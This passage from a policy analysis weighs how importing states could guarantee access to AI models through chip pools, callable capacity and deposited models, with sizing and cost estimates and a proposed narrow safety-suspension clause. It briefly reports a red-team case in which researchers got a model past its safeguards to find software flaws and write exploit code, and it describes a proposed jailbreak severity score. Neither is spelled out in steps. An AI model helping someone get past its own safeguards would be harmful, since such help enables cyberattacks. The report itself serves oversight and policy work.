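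Countries can usefully share the cost of training a model, which does not depend on how many of them use it afterwards. Suppose training costs $10 billion a year and a cutoff would cost each country $50 billion. A country acting alone should pay only if it thinks the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 20%. If five countries split the cost equally, that threshold falls to 4%. These figures are invented, and the example overstates the case for the plan. Each member must also pay for the chips that run the model, and a joint model well behind the American ones would prevent only part of the loss.

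A partner could still leave or stop paying. But each member could keep a full copy of the model's weights, which Iran could not do with Eurodif's plant. If a partner left, the others would still have the existing model and would lose only that partner's contribution to the next one. The project would remain exposed to American export controls on chips.

### How easily each promise can be withdrawn

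| Form | Example | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Pax Silica | Any signatory, by leaving or doing nothing | At once | Protest |
| Export licence | Chips for G42 | The supplier's government | At once, for goods not yet delivered | Little, unless the exporter challenges the decision |
| Commercial contract | A framework contract with a developer | The company when the term ends; its government at any time | Years, or hours after an order | Claim damages, unless the law forbade delivery |
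| Treaty or other binding agreement between governments | The US–UAE nuclear agreement | Either government | After notice, 90 days in that case | Consultations, or arbitration if the text provides for it |

A company's contract is more binding than a government's declaration, but either can fail if the supplier's government forbids delivery. A licence permits delivery but does not require it. The British fuel scheme attached the licence to an agreement between governments. None of the governments that discussed AI access in 2026 is known to have proposed an equivalent.

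A treaty can lapse too, but its notice period gives firms time to prepare. The hypothetical firm that loses $10 million a day without AI and needs 30 days to change developers would save $300 million with 30 days' warning. Washington could give that warning in a trade dispute without losing much. It would be much less willing to wait 30 days if it believed attackers were about to use a security flaw, which was close to the reason it gave in June.

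## What a guarantee of AI access would have to contain

A supplier state that sees an urgent security risk may cut off access to a model without notice, so a guarantee has to leave the importer with a model it can run while the two governments argue. It must also settle in advance the issues that caused trouble for the uranium and oil reserves, such as who judges a claim and whether the original seller can block a release.

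### Eight questions and three designs

Allied governments could guarantee AI access by owning a shared pool of installed chips. A state could also pay data-centre operators for the right to take over part of their capacity in an emergency, or a developer could deposit a model with a custodian, who would make it available under fixed criteria. The terms below adapt those of nuclear fuel banks and strategic energy reserves.

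| Question | Chips in an allied pool | Callable data-centre capacity | Deposited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it hold? | Installed chips with open-weight models loaded | A right to a set amount of computing | Weights, the software to run them and safety filters |
| Where? | In at least two member countries | Inside the state | Outside the developer's country |
| Who owns it? | An agency of the members | Private operators | The developer, though the custodian holds the copy |
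| What opens it? | Loss of contracted AI service for 48 hours | The same, or a national emergency | Loss of live access to the developer's models |
| Who decides? | The agency's head | The state, with a separate body approving | The custodian |
| Who could block it? | A host country, or the US by refusing new chips | The operator's home government | The developer's government, unless it has licensed release in advance |
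| What does the user pay and promise? | A yearly share and the cost of use; no resale | A yearly retainer and a fixed price for use; regular exercises | A yearly fee and a price per token; no copying |
| How do the parties renew it? | They replace a quarter of the chips each year | Operators replace chips in normal business | The developer deposits a newer model every six months |

All three designs take effect when service stops, whatever the reason. A 48-hour outage is much easier to prove than the reason for it. The Angarsk uranium reserve excludes technical and commercial failures, so someone has to establish why a supplier stopped deliveries. Japan's experience in 2010 shows how long that can take when the supplier denies having done anything.

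### An allied pool

A member that had lost its supplier would send its requests over the internet to the pool's machines in another member country, so no chips would have to be moved. But the host government could refuse to serve it, as a country could refuse to release gas stored for a neighbour. A pool treaty would need a rule like the EU's against such restrictions, and the members should spread the machines over several countries in case a host breaks that rule.

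The United States could also interfere with a pool that it did not own or host. It can withdraw licences and pressure companies, as Brookings notes, and its export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Members should therefore obtain one licence that covers every member for the chips' whole working life. The IAEA took a similar precaution when it refused to buy uranium from sellers whose conditions could block a release.

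The pool's chips could be built so that they can be switched off remotely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes "remote enforcement", in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate from another party. This would discourage smuggling, but whoever signed the certificates could shut down the pool by withholding them. Belfield also describes chips that start a large training run only when several parties approve. A pool could apply a similar rule to shutdowns, requiring several members to agree before anyone switched its chips off.

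### Capacity a state can call on

A state with data centres on its soil does not need a new international agency to guarantee its access to AI. It can pay operators a retainer for the right to use their machines when it needs them, and the machines can serve ordinary customers until then. It could also limit its ordinary computing contracts to operators that accept this arrangement, much as airlines commit aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet to qualify for the US government's peacetime airlift contracts.

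A guarantee could also borrow terms from the National Science and Technology Council's 2021 blueprint for an American computing reserve, which would let the programme office request activation in a crisis that fitted none of the planned criteria. Some commenters on the idea also asked for criteria for ending an activation, which would reassure operators that they will get their machines back. The contracts should cover confidential data from the start, because hospitals cannot negotiate the handling of patient records during an outage.

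The US government could forbid an American operator from honouring the contract, so local companies or the state itself should own enough chips to run the most important services.

### A deposited model

Businesses already buy something like this for ordinary software. Codekeeper, which sells the service, describes a contract among a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent. The contract specifies what the supplier deposits, how often it updates the deposit and when the agent may release it.

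Depositing the weights in another country is harder because sending them there is an export. The supplier's government would have to license both the deposit and its later use at the outset, much as the British fuel scheme attached the export licence to the agreement. If the custodian had to apply for a licence during a crisis, the government that caused the cutoff could refuse.

The custodian should run the model in its own data centre and sell the answers, but never hand over the weights. For example, Anthropic says some of Fable 5's safeguards are separate systems that screen requests and answers, so a state that received the weights without those filters would have something close to Mythos 5. The developer would also have to keep sending improved filters, and the custodian would have to test each new deposit, because damage might otherwise go unnoticed until a crisis.

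The parties could divide the decryption key among five institutions in different countries, any three of which could unlock the model. If each institution had an independent 10% chance of refusing a valid request, 0.9% of valid requests would be blocked, compared with 10% under a single keyholder. This improvement depends on the institutions deciding independently, so including three close allies of the supplier would be a poor choice, because they might refuse together.

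### How many chips one state needs

Suppose a state of 10 million people has 20,000 staff in hospitals, grid control, benefit offices and network defence who depend on AI. Each staff member's tools read and write a combined 5 million tokens a day, for a total of 100 billion. Usage in the busiest hour is three times the hourly average, and the state wants a quarter more chips than it needs at that hour, to allow for breakdowns.

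For the reserve, the state chooses the open-weight model Kimi K3. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports that one Nvidia B300 chip running this model processes 6,083 tokens a second when each user receives 50 a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so

chips needed = (100 billion ÷ 86,400) × 3 × 1.25 ÷ 6,083 ≈ 714.

Nvidia sells chips of this generation in racks of 72, so the state needs ten racks, or 720 chips.

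The throughput figure comes from a test with coding tasks, and a hospital's requests might run more slowly. StorageReview reports a similar result from a different benchmark, with 288 chips running an older open model at 1,555,110 tokens a second, or 5,400 per chip. The number of racks depends more on the choice of speed and model. If each user needs 100 tokens a second, Morph's figure falls to 4,051 per chip and the state needs 15 racks. With a smaller model it might need far fewer. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B300 at about $0.011 per million tokens, roughly a ninth of Morph's estimate for Kimi K3.

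IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $5.7 million to buy and install one rack and $240,000–410,000 a year to run it. Ten racks would cost $57 million. If they last four years, the state would pay $14.25 million a year for the machines and about $3.25 million a year to run them. The total would be $17.5 million a year, or $1.75 for each of its 10 million inhabitants. Interest and staff would add to the bill, though idle machines would use less electricity.

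Renting chips only during a crisis looks far cheaper than owning them. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips in November 2026. At that price, 720 chips cost about $2.8 million for 30 days. If the state had one such emergency every five years, it would spend $2.8 million on rent over that period, compared with $87.5 million to keep its own chips idle. But the chips might not be available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes large clusters as hard to rent in 2026.

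Ten such states could share a reserve. Suppose each needs it on 2% of days, about a week a year, and their emergencies are independent. A reserve big enough to serve two states at once would then fall short on about one day every three years.

| Arrangement | Chips in total | Yearly cost per state | Share of need met if one state loses supply | If all ten do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps its own | 7,200 | $17.5 million | 100% | 100% |
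| Ten share enough for two | 1,440 | $3.5 million | 100% | 20% |
| Ten share enough for five | 3,600 | $8.75 million | 100% | 50% |

Sharing saves each state up to $14 million a year and works well for fires, bankruptcies and disputes between one importer and its supplier. It works badly when an order cuts off every foreign customer at once, as the one in June did. Members of the smallest pool would then have only a fifth of the computing their essential services need, so each would have to decide beforehand which services come first.

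Renting out the chips saves money without that weakness. If a state rented out its 720 chips for half the hours in a year at $5.45 per chip-hour, it would earn $17.2 million, almost the whole cost of its reserve. Customers would want a discount for accepting interruptions, and the income would shrink as the chips aged. Chips released between 2020 and 2023 now rent for a median of $1.60 an hour, which would still bring in $5 million a year. Callable capacity is therefore a better buy than an idle reserve for a state that can host data centres, and a shared pool makes most sense for states that cannot.

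Reserves of this size would hardly affect the chip market. Full reserves for all ten states would cost $570 million to install, while *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts worldwide spending on data centres this year at almost $1 trillion.

### Why governments fund their own AI

Supporters of fuel guarantees hoped that assured supply would dissuade states from enriching uranium. The same reasoning applies to AI only if governments build their own systems mainly because they fear a cutoff. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects, finds a wider set of motives: security, economic gain, culture and autonomy. A guarantee would satisfy the desire for autonomy and address part of the concern about security. It would not help a government that wants local jobs, a model fluent in its own language, or military systems that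 no ally can inspect.

There are often several reasons for a single AI project. South Korea's government helped fund A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model that a group led by SK Telecom trained from scratch. The model's technical report mentions reducing reliance on foreign models and modelling Korean language and culture, and the government also wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers. Even a perfect guarantee of access would remove only the first of these reasons.

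The index does not classify projects by motive, so it cannot show how many a guarantee would stop, but its spending figures suggest the number would be small. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the UAE spends heavily despite having better access to American chips than most countries. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A government that only wanted to survive an American cutoff would be unlikely to build with American companies.

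CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce demand for their own frontier computing. Such applications might satisfy a health ministry that wants a good diagnostic tool, but are less likely to satisfy an industry ministry.

If a guarantee of AI access does little to discourage countries from building their own facilities, that matters less than it would for uranium. A new enrichment plant can make weapons material, whereas a new national data centre mostly adds capacity that neighbours could use in an emergency. Importers can therefore judge the guarantee mainly by whether it keeps their services running.

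### Suspending a dangerous model

No American government is likely to promise never to suspend a model that proves dangerous, and America's allies shouldn't want such a promise. A guarantee needs an exception for safety, but it is worth very little if the supplier alone decides when the exception applies.

The June order began with a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat its comparison.

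Officials described their aims more broadly. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove reported. These remarks show that an exception for "national interests" would permit almost any suspension, though they don't prove that the security concern was a pretext.

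A narrower exception might read:

1. The supplier's government may suspend a named model at once, but must describe the specific danger in writing to a review panel within three days.
2. The danger must go beyond what models still on sale can already do.
3. The suspension applies equally to domestic and foreign customers, apart from named users whom the government suspects of planning an attack.
4. It lapses after ten days unless the panel extends it.
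5. Older models stay available, and the suspension itself entitles importers to draw on their reserve.

Under the equal-treatment rule, an order issued on a false alarm would also hurt domestic customers. Without the rule, once developers can verify users' nationality, an order against foreigners will not affect American customers, and the government will be more tempted to issue one. Opening the reserve lets the importer keep its essential services running while the panel deliberates, which removes much of the exporter's leverage. Under the ten-day limit, the June order would have lapsed on 22 June, eight days before the government lifted it.

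The panel would need a scale for judging danger, and Anthropic says the industry has no agreed one. It is drafting a score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for "jailbreaks", techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The score would measure how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored low for what it added to existing tools. The panel should have experts who do not work for AI developers check the scale.

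Secrecy is a harder problem. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June order as part of a shift in which decisions about who may use AI models move from open politics into national security. A panel that could not see classified evidence would have to trust the government it was meant to check. Its members would need security clearance, and a supplier would probably share evidence only with close allies. The panel might also let a dangerous model return too soon.

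A government could avoid the clause by asking a developer to withdraw a model voluntarily, as one asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This is another reason the reserve should open whenever service stops, whatever legal form the stoppage takes.

A supplier that deposited a model would have to give up its sole veto over that model but could keep some control. It might deposit only models that had been in public use for six months, which would leave importers about 7 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If someone later discovered a serious danger, the panel could tell the custodian to go back to the previous deposit. Washington might accept this arrangement for a model like Fable 5 with its filters in place, but it seems very unlikely to accept it for Mythos 5.

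### Chips as a reward for compliance

Belfield proposes that suppliers use access to chips to spread safety rules. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set standards for training the most advanced systems and check that countries enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for exports of nuclear material.

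Members of the agreement would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners. This register could begin with reports from only six companies. Members would then add random audits and security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last stage, and a country that came into compliance could regain access. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips are hard to stockpile, so a country that cannot buy new ones soon falls behind.

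The agreement's great advantage for an importer is that an agency would apply published standards, whereas the Commerce Department now decides alone. But the agreement would permit exports to compliant states without requiring them. It would become a guarantee only if members accepted a duty to license those exports promptly, as Russia did for the Angarsk uranium.

Belfield acknowledges that critics may call the scheme unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Large chip buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions. Belfield replies that export controls already restrict chips and will probably continue, so the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to gain access. That is a fair answer for a country under tight controls, but it will not persuade one that can already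 buy chips without accepting new inspections.

Belfield's other proposal is a project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Allies would contribute money, chipmaking, researchers and energy. The project would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that pay more get more of the technology and earlier access. Belfield compares the project with private and purely national ones on seven criteria and ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

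The project has a serious flaw as protection against a cutoff. Belfield expects the machines to be in the United States and the US government to make the main decisions, with allies consulted and free to leave. An ally that left would lose access to machines it had helped pay for. Belfield notes that the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after they had contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) makes a similar complaint about American AI infrastructure and the AUKUS defence pact with Australia and Britain. Allies could reduce the risk by contributing only if a usable copy of each model is kept in allied custody.

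### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong frame

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison Belfield relies on. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers have moved them into China, Chinese companies may eventually make equivalents, and better algorithms can partly replace them. Trained models are software, which people can copy without limit.

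Belfield replies that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each nuclear product under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. But Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the prices in the sizing example, that sum would buy about 2,000 chips, enough for the essential services of nearly three of the invented states but far too few for a leading developer. Suppliers can therefore slow a rival that wants to train frontier models, but they will struggle to stop a country from running good existing ones. Chip controls may also weaken with time, and the article is right that they mostly provide a temporary lead.

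The article's other main objection is that having even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This difference is a good argument against trying to ban AI from whole countries, but it is an advantage for supply assurance. A reactor stops without the right fuel, while a hospital that loses the best model can do much of its work with a weaker one, so a reserve of older models is worth keeping.

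The June suspension also showed that the best AI can be withheld, at least for a time. Foreigners could still get chips and open-weight models but could not use Fable 5, because its weights had never left the developer's control. A guarantee is useful whenever a supplier can withhold something the buyer cannot quickly replace, even if it is not as scarce as uranium.

The article argues for building instead on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. These would be good models for a group drafting the severity scale for safety suspensions. Importers would still need to secure supply separately, because standards bodies do not replace a service that stops.
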